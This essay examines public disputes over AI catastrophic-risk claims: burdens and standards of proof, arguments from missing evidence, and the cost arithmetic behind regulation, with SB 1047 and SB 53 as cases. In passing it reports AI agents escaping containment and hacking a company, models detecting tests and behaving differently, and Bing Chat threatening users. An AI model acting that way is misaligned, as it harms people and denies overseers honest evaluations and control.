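# Public campaigns against AI risk claims and the demand for proof

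## What is in dispute, and who is arguing

In most public arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), scientists, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies say that advanced systems could cause grave harm, up to a catastrophe that kills very large numbers of people. Opponents reply that nobody has proved this, and that governments should not impose binding rules until somebody does. Legislatures or governors then have to decide how much proof is enough, and bills pass or fail on that decision.

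California had this dispute in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter against the bill from Representative Zoe Lofgren of California and several colleagues, who saw "little scientific evidence of harm" on the scale of mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that the companies acknowledge the risks as real and growing, and he rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical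 basis. Newsom and Wiener both wanted rules before a disaster, but they disagreed over whether the existing evidence justified this bill.

### Three kinds of risk claim

A risk claim is a statement that AI causes, or could cause, a specified harm. Some risk claims are about harm that has already happened, some are about an ability that testers have measured and that someone could use to cause harm, and some are forecasts. How far anyone can prove a claim depends heavily on which kind it is.

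Some of the harms in dispute have already happened. According to *It's going to be fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, discovered in July 2026 that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken out of the sealed computing environment meant to hold them and hacked a private company. Investigators can establish an event like this from computer logs and the victim's records. People may still argue about the cause, or about whether something worse would follow on a larger scale. They may also lack the records, since the developer holds most of them. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, who could see the messages, but Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

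A measured capability is something a system has done under test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts to review evidence of this kind. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026) gives the example from it of an AI agent that finished among the best 5% of teams in a big cybersecurity competition in 2025. Others can check a result like that because the organisers have the scores and other testers can set similar problems. It is harder to tell from the score what the agent could do outside the contest, where the puzzles are not set in advance and people may be guarding a real hospital network. AAP also reports that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A strong result therefore proves more than a weak one, because an agent that fails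 may lack the skill or may simply behave differently when somebody is testing it.

Forecasts are the hardest claims to prove. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. Nobody can check that number in advance, and events may not settle it afterwards, because a 1-in-4 danger fails to occur three times out of four. Weather forecasters can test their probabilities by making thousands of predictions and counting how many come true. For AI catastrophe, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Estimates therefore vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*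 (Field, 2025) contrasts the 99% estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, with the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the probability is effectively zero. Outsiders can still examine the reasoning behind a forecast and check whether its intermediate steps are appearing in tests.

Reports of expert opinion also need careful reading. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns against building AI far smarter than humans. He told TVW, Washington state's public affairs broadcaster, that the median view among researchers in surveys by the group AI Impacts is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Field instead reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. The figures are compatible, but Scher's claim is stronger because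 a catastrophe need not kill everybody.

People on both sides judge one kind of claim by a test that suits another. In her letter, Lofgren asked for evidence of harm, which is the right test for a claim about an accident. But SB 1047 rested on a forecast of mass casualties, and there will be no evidence of that kind until the forecast comes true. A campaigner who treats one hacking incident as proof that AI will escape human control makes the opposite mistake.

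### Four terms

Burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if nobody supplies any. It falls on the people who warn if a state regulates only after someone demonstrates a danger, and on the developer if a state allows a model on to the market only after the developer demonstrates safety. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) places the burden on developers. So does *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that takes its reason from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent in the Nuclear Tests case: the party that creates a threat may hold most of the information about it. Even David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology and thinks the present alarm "is becoming a panic", told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "it is on them to make their products safe". But he sees no need for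 the government to step in, which leaves it unclear who would judge whether the companies had succeeded.

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before someone accepts a claim or acts on it. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, while criminal juries must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. In AI policy, the researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask that risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" where policy is "highly committal", in an article that Casper and colleagues quote. On that view, a ban needs much stronger evidence than a duty to publish documents. California's second attempt, SB 53, was the lighter kind of policy. Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets up a channel for reporting incidents and protects whistleblowers. The California Governor's Office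 (2025), in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, presented the law as a response to an expert report that Newsom had commissioned.

An evidence gap is the difference between what a decision-maker needs to know and what anyone has measured or published. A governor weighing SB 1047 would have wanted to know how likely a future model was to help someone cause mass casualties. Test scores for existing models, expert opinion and statements from AI companies are relevant, but they don't establish that likelihood.

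Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If a chatbot and a library book explain how to pick a lock equally well, the chatbot's marginal risk is close to nil. But if the chatbot coaches thousands of people who would have given up on the book, its marginal risk may be large even though the information was already public. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI. This position puts a fairly high burden of proof on those who want new rules. Casper and colleagues, who quote Casado, object that any estimate of *future* marginal risk will be somewhat speculative, so a lawmaker who waits for a firm one may wait indefinitely.

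### Who is arguing

A researcher who doubts a claim, a company that wants to avoid a law, and a safety campaigner who wants compulsory testing can all say "we need more evidence". The researcher offers reasons and ought to change position when the results change. A firm or party that campaigns against a risk claim wants an outcome, usually no law or a later one, and picks evidence that supports it. Campaigners who promote risk claims also want an outcome and are tempted to do the same. Yampolskiy separates "intellectual" scepticism, which aims at understanding, from "politicized" scepticism, which has other motives. He takes the distinction from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), whose 2018 paper on the subject appears in GCRI's *October Newsletter*. Baum found only small hints of politicised scepticism at the time, but saw potential for much more if regulation became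 a serious prospect.

In practice the roles overlap. Casper and colleagues found that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose, but they also caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one bloc. Yampolskiy acknowledges that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if his field flourished. Such interests are a good reason to check an argument more carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

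The main groups are these:

- Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They hold most of the data about their own systems.
- Investors, such as Casado's firm and Sacks, who has a government role as well.
- Academic sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on the risk. LeCun, whose career spans university and industry, thinks the fear of an AI takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling everyone's information.
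- Safety organisations, which want quite different things. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for frontier developers. Irreplaceable, a newer campaign group, wants a halt to all frontier development.
- Elected officials, who do not divide neatly by party. Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047, is a Democrat like Wiener. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. President Trump called AI risks a "hoax" in September 2026, as ABC News (2026), in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, reported, yet some Republicans have joined proposals to slow development, according to the Associated Press.

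Some experts appear to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated but still deserve concern. Of the 111 who answered Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Unless many people skipped a question, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, so an expert who calls the risks overstated does not necessarily think they are imaginary. The percentages are a rough guide at best because only about one in ten of those Field emailed replied.

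### Early surveys of the objections

Researchers who worried about AI began cataloguing objections to their concerns before the subject reached legislatures. Yampolskiy sorted the objections into six categories. Some concern priorities (human-level AI is too far off to matter) or technical points (we can always turn it off). Others hold that safety work is impossible today, or that humanity should let smarter beings win. Yampolskiy puts a fifth group under bias, including the complaint that safety researchers do not write code, and the sixth category is miscellaneous.

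He also distinguished sceptics from deniers. In his usage, a denier rejects concern even about systems already in use, while doubt about superintelligence counts as scepticism because such systems do not exist and nobody can test them. The distinction is fair, but his formal definition of denial refers to doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He explains in the same paper that the safety field grew up outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. A consensus among people who entered a field because they were worried is weak grounds for calling anyone else a denier.

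*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title as an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, groups objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", it discusses the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety mechanisms for a hypothetical general AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI already operates in the world, so safety researchers have something to work on. Their reply is reasonable and has become stronger since. But classifying every objection as an error leaves no room for objections that turn out to be right, and Yampolskiy had conceded in his earlier paper that sceptics of the first AI boom were right to doubt its promises.

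Field later tested one of Yampolskiy's explanations, that sceptics do not know the literature. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were indeed the least familiar with safety concepts, which Field takes as a case for better communication. But it could equally be that researchers who find the worry unconvincing see no reason to read about it.

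Parts of both surveys are now out of date. In 2021 Yampolskiy was writing mostly about systems that nobody had built, whereas the Associated Press now describes frontier models that have "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". Warnings now also come from inside the industry, although Yampolskiy expected people whose careers and stock options depend on AI to resist the idea that it is unsafe, as tobacco and oil companies had resisted the evidence against their products. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS News that "there are real dangers" and that the industry had lied about them, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, signalled to staff that he was willing to slow frontier work unilaterally, according to the Los Angeles Times.

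*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), written from the left, suggests that heavy spending by Anthropic and OpenAI could be the real reason for talk of a slowdown, and that existing laws would be enough. A chief executive has access to internal tests, so his warning can't be dismissed as ignorant. But it shows only what he believes or wants others to believe, so the forecast still needs separate evidence.

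The objections have also changed. Yampolskiy's 2021 list has no heading for marginal risk, though one entry, that malevolent AI is no worse than malevolent humans, comes close. It also has no heading for regulatory capture, the worry that large firms will shape the rules to shut out smaller rivals. TVW reports that LeCun now calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger.

### Timeline

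- May 2023: Leading AI scientists sign a statement, which Field quotes, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- July 2026: OpenAI discovers that its agents have escaped containment and hacked a company.
- September 2026: Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"; within days Trump calls the risks a "hoax".
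- 4 December 2026: The Associated Press reports that Democrats, who retake Congress in 2027, plan to pursue AI safeguards.

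## When missing evidence counts against a claim

When Lofgren and her colleagues objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from AI, they came close to what logicians call the argument from ignorance, which is to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Campaigners who warn about AI argue the same way when they treat a developer's failure to prove a system safe as proof that it is dangerous.

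Most handbooks of logic class the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), a paper on argumentation theory, gives two examples: nobody has proved that God does not exist, so God exists; and nobody has proved that God exists, so God does not exist. The two arguments have the same form but opposite conclusions, so the form alone cannot support either.

### Sound and unsound versions

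People nevertheless argue from missing evidence every day and get the right answer. Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, describes a traveller who reads the timetable for the Belfast to Dublin train, finds no mention of Newry and concludes that the train does not stop there. This is reasonable because the timetable lists every stop and the traveller has read all of it. More generally, Cummings requires that the record contain all the relevant information and that somebody competent have searched it thoroughly. If the timetable is out of date or missing a page, the conclusion no longer follows.

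Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, likewise treats the argument as sometimes reasonable and sometimes fallacious. *Conceptualizing fallacies* draws from his articles the test of whether the arguer can truthfully add that evidence would have turned up if the claim were true. Chemists who say that nobody has shown the fungicide quintozene to harm people can add this, because they have run experiments that could have shown harm. Walton's fallacious cases often involve a reversed burden of proof that the other side can hardly meet. In the McCarthy hearings of the 1950s, investigators accused people of communism because nothing in the files disproved it. A demand that a developer prove its model will *never* escape human control has a similar fault, since no finite number of tests could prove that.

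The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst take the stricter view that the argument is always a fallacy, partly because the arguer forgets that one can take no position. They do not count a criminal acquittal as an example, because the court concludes only that the prosecution has not proved guilt. Tuzet (2015) makes a related distinction between inferring something from missing evidence and applying a rule about what to presume when evidence is missing. Similarly, Newsom's veto decided only that one bill would not become law, which is compatible with almost any view of how dangerous AI is.

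### How far a failed search should lower the probability

Walton's extra premise is rarely just true or false, because usually the evidence would probably have turned up, or only might have. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) deals with this by using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new information. In one example, researchers test a drug for toxicity and see no toxic effect. How strongly this supports the conclusion that the drug is harmless depends on how likely the test was to reveal toxicity, how often it gives false alarms and how plausible toxicity was beforehand. In this treatment, the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them has the same structure as good arguments, but it is weak because nobody thinks our tests could detect a ghost and few people thought ghosts likely to begin with.

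For a risk claim, the theorem gives a short rule:

odds after finding nothing = prior odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here d is the chance that evidence would have appeared by now if the risk were real, and f is the chance that a false alarm would have appeared by now if it were not. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9.

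Suppose regulators face 1,000 risk claims, of which 100 are real, and f is 5%. If d is 30%, a search misses 70 of the real risks and correctly finds nothing for 855 of the other 900 claims. Of the 925 claims for which the search finds nothing, 70 are real, or about 7.6%. If d is 95%, the search misses only 5 real risks, and the share falls to 5 in 860, or about 0.6%. The table also shows how a positive finding changes the probability that a claim is real.

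| d | Probability before | After finding nothing | After finding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.6% | 68% |

How much "no evidence" counts against a claim therefore depends on how good the search was. Someone who thought the risk 10% likely should still think it nearly that likely after a weak search finds nothing. If the same search did find something, the probability would rise to 40%. Hahn and Oaksford note that a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one for a wide range of clinical and psychological tests.

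British officials ignored this in the 1980s, when a fatal brain disease called BSE spread among cattle. They encouraged the public to keep eating beef on the grounds that there was no evidence people could catch the disease. Cummings points out that scientists already expected a long incubation period, so d was close to zero in the early months. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) found that some official statements suggested both that beef was safe and that BSE could not pass to humans, without mentioning that the safety of beef depended on precautions. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught the disease.

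Officials can also cite a search for evidence on a question it was not suited to answer. In December 2011 England's Chief Medical Officer told women with breast implants made by the French company PIP that there was no evidence of a link to cancer or of a higher risk of rupture. The regulator had tested the filling for toxicity and reviewed cancer records. Those checks were relevant to the cancer risk but hardly to whether the shell would split. Six months later an expert group reported that PIP implants were about two to six times as likely as others to rupture or leak.

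Sometimes a search that finds nothing is good enough to settle the matter. Some researchers had linked a virus called XMRV to chronic fatigue syndrome. Another team then tested patients and healthy people without knowing which samples came from whom. In the title of its paper, the team claimed only an "absence of evidence" of infection. *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, a commentary by a retrovirus specialist, calls the result "firm evidence of absence".

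Even if AI could eventually cause the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, there was almost no chance of seeing them by 2024, so Lofgren could infer very little from their absence. Evidence about capabilities would have been more informative, since a system that could help to kill thousands of people ought to show some of the necessary skills in tests. But tests may be less likely to reveal those skills than they seem, because some models behave differently when they detect a test, and because a small trial, in biology for example, can easily miss a modest effect.

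Repeating a weak search helps much only if the repetitions are independent. If ten independent searches each had a 30% chance of finding evidence for a true claim and all found nothing, they would lower a 10% probability to about 0.3%, roughly what one excellent search achieves. But if ten laboratories run the same test and the model can recognise it, their results provide little more evidence than one.

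The rule also applies to people who promote risk claims. If a forecaster had said that AI would kill a million people by 2025, the absence of those deaths would refute the forecast, because nobody could have overlooked them. The same absence barely weakens a forecast for 2035, but its author should be able to name something that ought to appear by 2028. An advocate who insists that missing evidence never counts is treating d as equal to f, as in the first row of the table, where a positive finding would not count either.

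### How sure a government needs to be

A governor cannot decide what to do from a probability alone. *On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) discusses Walton's example of a gun that may or may not be loaded. Walton says that a person who does not know should infer that it is loaded. Hinton replies that we infer only that it *might* be loaded, and act accordingly because a mistake could kill somebody. It can be prudent to act on a possibility without believing it is true.

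The size of the stakes can be put into the arithmetic. Suppose a safety measure costs C, whether or not the risk is real. If the risk is real, the loss would be L, and the measure would avert a share r of it. When the probability that the risk is real is p, the measure saves p × r × L on average. It is worth its cost when that product is larger than C, or in other words when

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would avert 10% of a possible $1 trillion loss. It would save $100 billion if the risk is real, so it is worth adopting if the probability of the risk is above 1%. A government that starts with a probability of 10% should adopt the measure if a weak search finds nothing and lowers the probability to 7.6%, but should drop it if a strong search finds nothing and lowers the probability to 0.6%. In both cases, the government would have heard that there was "no evidence"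 of the risk.

How probable a loss must be to justify a measure depends on the measure's cost and effectiveness as well as the size of the loss. If the possible loss were $1 trillion, a pause in development that cost $100 billion and averted half of it would need a probability above 20%. A reporting duty that cost $10 million and averted only 0.5% of it would need a probability above 0.2%. This supports the view of Bommasani and his co-authors that highly committal policies need stronger evidence, but a larger possible loss would lower the threshold.

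Philosophers of science made a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also asked how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic bomb test, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, as Henschen recounts in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*. Heather Douglas has since made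 the argument central to her account of science. In a passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, she asks scientists to consider the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

Laboratories that test AI models make this choice whenever they decide what counts as a dangerous result. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms, so d and f increase together. Testers cannot determine by measurement whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

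Jeffrey (1956) rejected the argument because, on his view, scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They assign probabilities, and other people decide what to do about them. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right. Isaac Levi, another critic, distinguished accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. None of this helps a governor, who has to sign a bill or veto it. Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth asking for in a public hearing. An expert who tells legislators that "there is no evidence" has usually decided for them how much evidence is enough, whereas giving a range of probabilities leaves that decision to them.

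### Objections to the rule

Critics say the probabilities are invented. The best known, Narayanan and Kapoor, see no past data with which to calibrate such forecasts. The sceptic Michael Shermer, whom Yampolskiy quotes, complains that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of steps, any one of which could fail. If a scenario needs five steps, its probability is 8% when each step has a 60% chance and 33% when each has an 80% chance, so a modest disagreement about each step changes the answer fourfold. Yampolskiy replies that there are countless routes to a dangerous system, which raises the probability by an amount nobody can state.

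I don't think this objection defeats the rule, because deciding only requires judging whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

A legislator who won't give a number and won't spend $1 billion is acting as if the risk were below 1%, unless the refusal to spend rests on doubts about the law's cost or benefit. Those doubts can be serious, because the share of the loss the law would avert (r) is as much a guess as the probability of catastrophe (p). If the law would avert only 0.1% of the loss, the threshold rises to 100%, and the law would do no better than break even if catastrophe were certain without it. A campaigner gains nothing by offering a figure and challenging opponents to produce a better one. Hinton notes that John Locke used the name *argumentum ad ignorantiam* for this tactic in 1690.

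The rule also compares acting now only with never acting, but a government can often wait. Suppose a free test with d at 95% and f at 5% will report in six months. With a 10% risk, acting now is worth $9 billion on average after costs. Waiting, and acting only if the test finds something, is worth about $9.4 billion, because the government would spend the $1 billion in only 14% of cases. That advantage disappears if the delay lets through about 4% of the harm that the measure would have averted. So a request for more evidence is reasonable when a good test will report soon and the danger is further off, and much weaker when nobody has planned the test.

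Very large losses cause a different problem. Someone who counts future generations might put the loss at $100,000 trillion. The threshold for the same measure is then one in ten million, which almost any story will seem to meet. An opponent can tell an equally thin story in which regulation prevents AI from stopping some future plague, and the same arithmetic will then support the opposite policy. Hinton compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. A workable defence is to ignore any probability that isn't based on evidence about how the harm would happen. This rule will miss some real dangers that arrive without warning. It also does not rule out the main AI forecasts, because Amodei's 1 in 4 and the survey median of about 10% are far above one in ten million. It does count against advocates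 who fall back on saying "even a one-in-a-million chance would be enough".

False alarms also do harm, and the rule guarantees many of them. If a government paid for a hundred $1 billion measures, each against a different risk with a 1% probability, on average ninety-nine of those risks would never materialize. The spending might still be sensible, as fire insurance is, but voters would see ninety-nine failed predictions. False alarms also get more attention than corrections. According to the commentary on XMRV, positive findings often appear in high-profile journals and negative ones in specialist journals. A full estimate of C has to include the cost of compliance, the useful products that a regulation delays, and the trust that warnings lose when nothing happens.

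The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the broadest criticism of this kind in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, which examines the precautionary principle. The mild form of the principle, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger forms require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Sunstein argued that the strong forms forbid everything, because both regulating and doing nothing create risks. He suggested that people think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, a strict rule on AI might delay a medical discovery, while the lack of one might allow an accident, so a strong form would forbid both choices. Sunstein did not conclude that governments should wait for proof,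 and he favoured a narrower principle for catastrophes that takes account of what precautions cost. His criticism does not rule out the mild form or the threshold rule, since both also consider that cost.

### Who carries the burden: drugs and ordinary products

The law already places the burden of proof differently for different products. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and, since 1962, that it works before selling it, and the regulator does not have to show that it is dangerous. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's safety data inadequate, although she had no proof of harm. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed it.

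Makers of ladders and toasters mostly don't need permission to sell them. Someone injured by a product must usually prove, on the civil standard, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This lets useful products reach buyers quickly, and courts learn about real harms instead of imagined ones. It works badly when the maker holds the evidence, or when the damage is larger than the maker could pay for. A loss of $1 trillion would bankrupt nearly any company, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter companies from risking one.

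The two systems also produce different amounts of evidence. Drug companies have to search for harm before they can sell a drug, so "no evidence of harm" from a completed set of trials comes with a fairly high d. A toaster maker can say the same without ever having looked for harm. SB 53 is closer to the second system, since it does not require developers to prove a model safe before release. Requiring developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would move the law towards the first.

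Drug approval delays good medicines while trials run, and the trials can miss rare harms. Cummings describes a panel that finds no evidence of harm in a trial of 10,000 patients and safely concludes that there is none. That reasoning holds for common side effects, but if a drug kills one patient in 50,000, such a trial has only about an 18% chance of including even one death. Regulators make up for this by collecting reports after approval and withdrawing drugs that prove dangerous, which works because the first few cases harm only a few people.

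## The case for requiring strong evidence before regulating

If governments treated AI models like new drugs and made developers prove safety first, they would also delay useful systems. Many researchers and investors think nobody has supplied evidence strong enough to justify that delay. They hold some version of evidence-based AI policy, the position that governments should not adopt binding rules on AI until they have strong scientific evidence to base them on. They disagree about how long to wait and which rules are burdensome enough to need that evidence.

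### Forecasts without data

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case against acting on forecasts of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology, they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact, which nobody has ever seen, from thousands of small impacts and the known relation between size and frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have neither past cases nor a reliable model of how future systems, companies and governments will behave, so they must rely on personal judgment.

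Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. A measure worth adopting only if the risk exceeds 1% would be justified by the experts' median but not by the superforecasters'.

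Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a forecaster's record is little help in judging their estimates of rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, because the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly on that one. Somebody who inflates every one-in-a-million danger to 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

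Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than they suggest, at least for dangers that occur often. But a good record of forecasting floods or bank failures would still be weak evidence of skill at judging something that has never happened.

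They also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that restricts the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, must be able to explain the restriction to the people who lose by it. They therefore put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. For the same reason, they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it.

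They still want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably *increase* the risk. A reader commenting under the essay asked how they could know that given so much uncertainty, and whether policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The essay answers neither question. The first is awkward for them because past data supports a prediction that restrictions would backfire no better than it supports a prediction of catastrophe.

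### Arguments that no evidence could refute

Some critics go further and say that no evidence could disprove certain arguments for catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by acknowledging that their opponents expect this work to destroy the world. They say a book with that title should be full of evidence for its claim, but that this one is not.

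Much of the dispute is about whether evidence from today's systems applies to much stronger ones. Critics of the book point out that developers have made successive models safer by trial and error. Its defenders answer that humanity will get only one try with a system strong enough to take over, so success with weak models doesn't show that such a system would be safe. If that is true, bad behaviour in weak models doesn't show that such a system would be dangerous either.

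Defenders have a better reply, which is that people who warned about general AI made predictions that could have failed. They said, for example, that such systems were possible and would arrive within decades, when many experts disagreed. Their forecasts are untestable only when compared with those of opponents who also expect very powerful AI but think it will be harmless, and those opponents' forecasts are just as untestable. A commenter on a repost of the essay also objected that Barnett and colleagues would let only empirical evidence count. The defenders' logic is sound, but it leaves neither side with a tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the burden of proof makes that a bigger problem for whoever wants the government to stop the other side's work.

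The charge does not reach claims about measured capabilities, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will be a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers first invent a method, companies then build products with it, and people and organisations slowly learn to use them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further in dangerous settings. One widely used program for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

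If this is right, governments will have time to see harms and respond to them. The essay recommends resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from any source. To guard against bioterrorism, for instance, governments would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which also works against terrorists who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open models. They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave many applications dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model would affect every application that relies on it.

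"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, asks policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Funding research, requiring transparency, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers all meet that test. The paper also cautiously recommends promoting open models, but concedes that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. This recommendation fails the paper's own test, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

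The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* restated the two authors' position in May 2026. It answered a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal but thought AI's hacking and biological capabilities justified restricting what companies may release. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with their argument, quotes their three objections to such restrictions: the restrictions rest on anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

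Two months later OpenAI's agents hacked a company, so at least one kind of harm has already happened. The argument from slow adoption does not account for this harm, because the agents did their damage without any hospital or factory having adopted them. The incident does not show that a licence would have prevented the attack. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument also does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

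### Marginal risk and the cost of bad rules

The investor Casado (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He argues that the rules governments have developed for computer systems over decades already apply to AI, and that governments should add new ones only for a marginal risk. He uses this term more narrowly than most people do, to mean a new class of danger that forces a change in the whole approach to policy. His example is the internet, which brought computer worms and left the countries most reliant on computers most exposed. He contrasts this with proposals to build secret access into phones and encryption, which he says have failed every time and may have weakened security.

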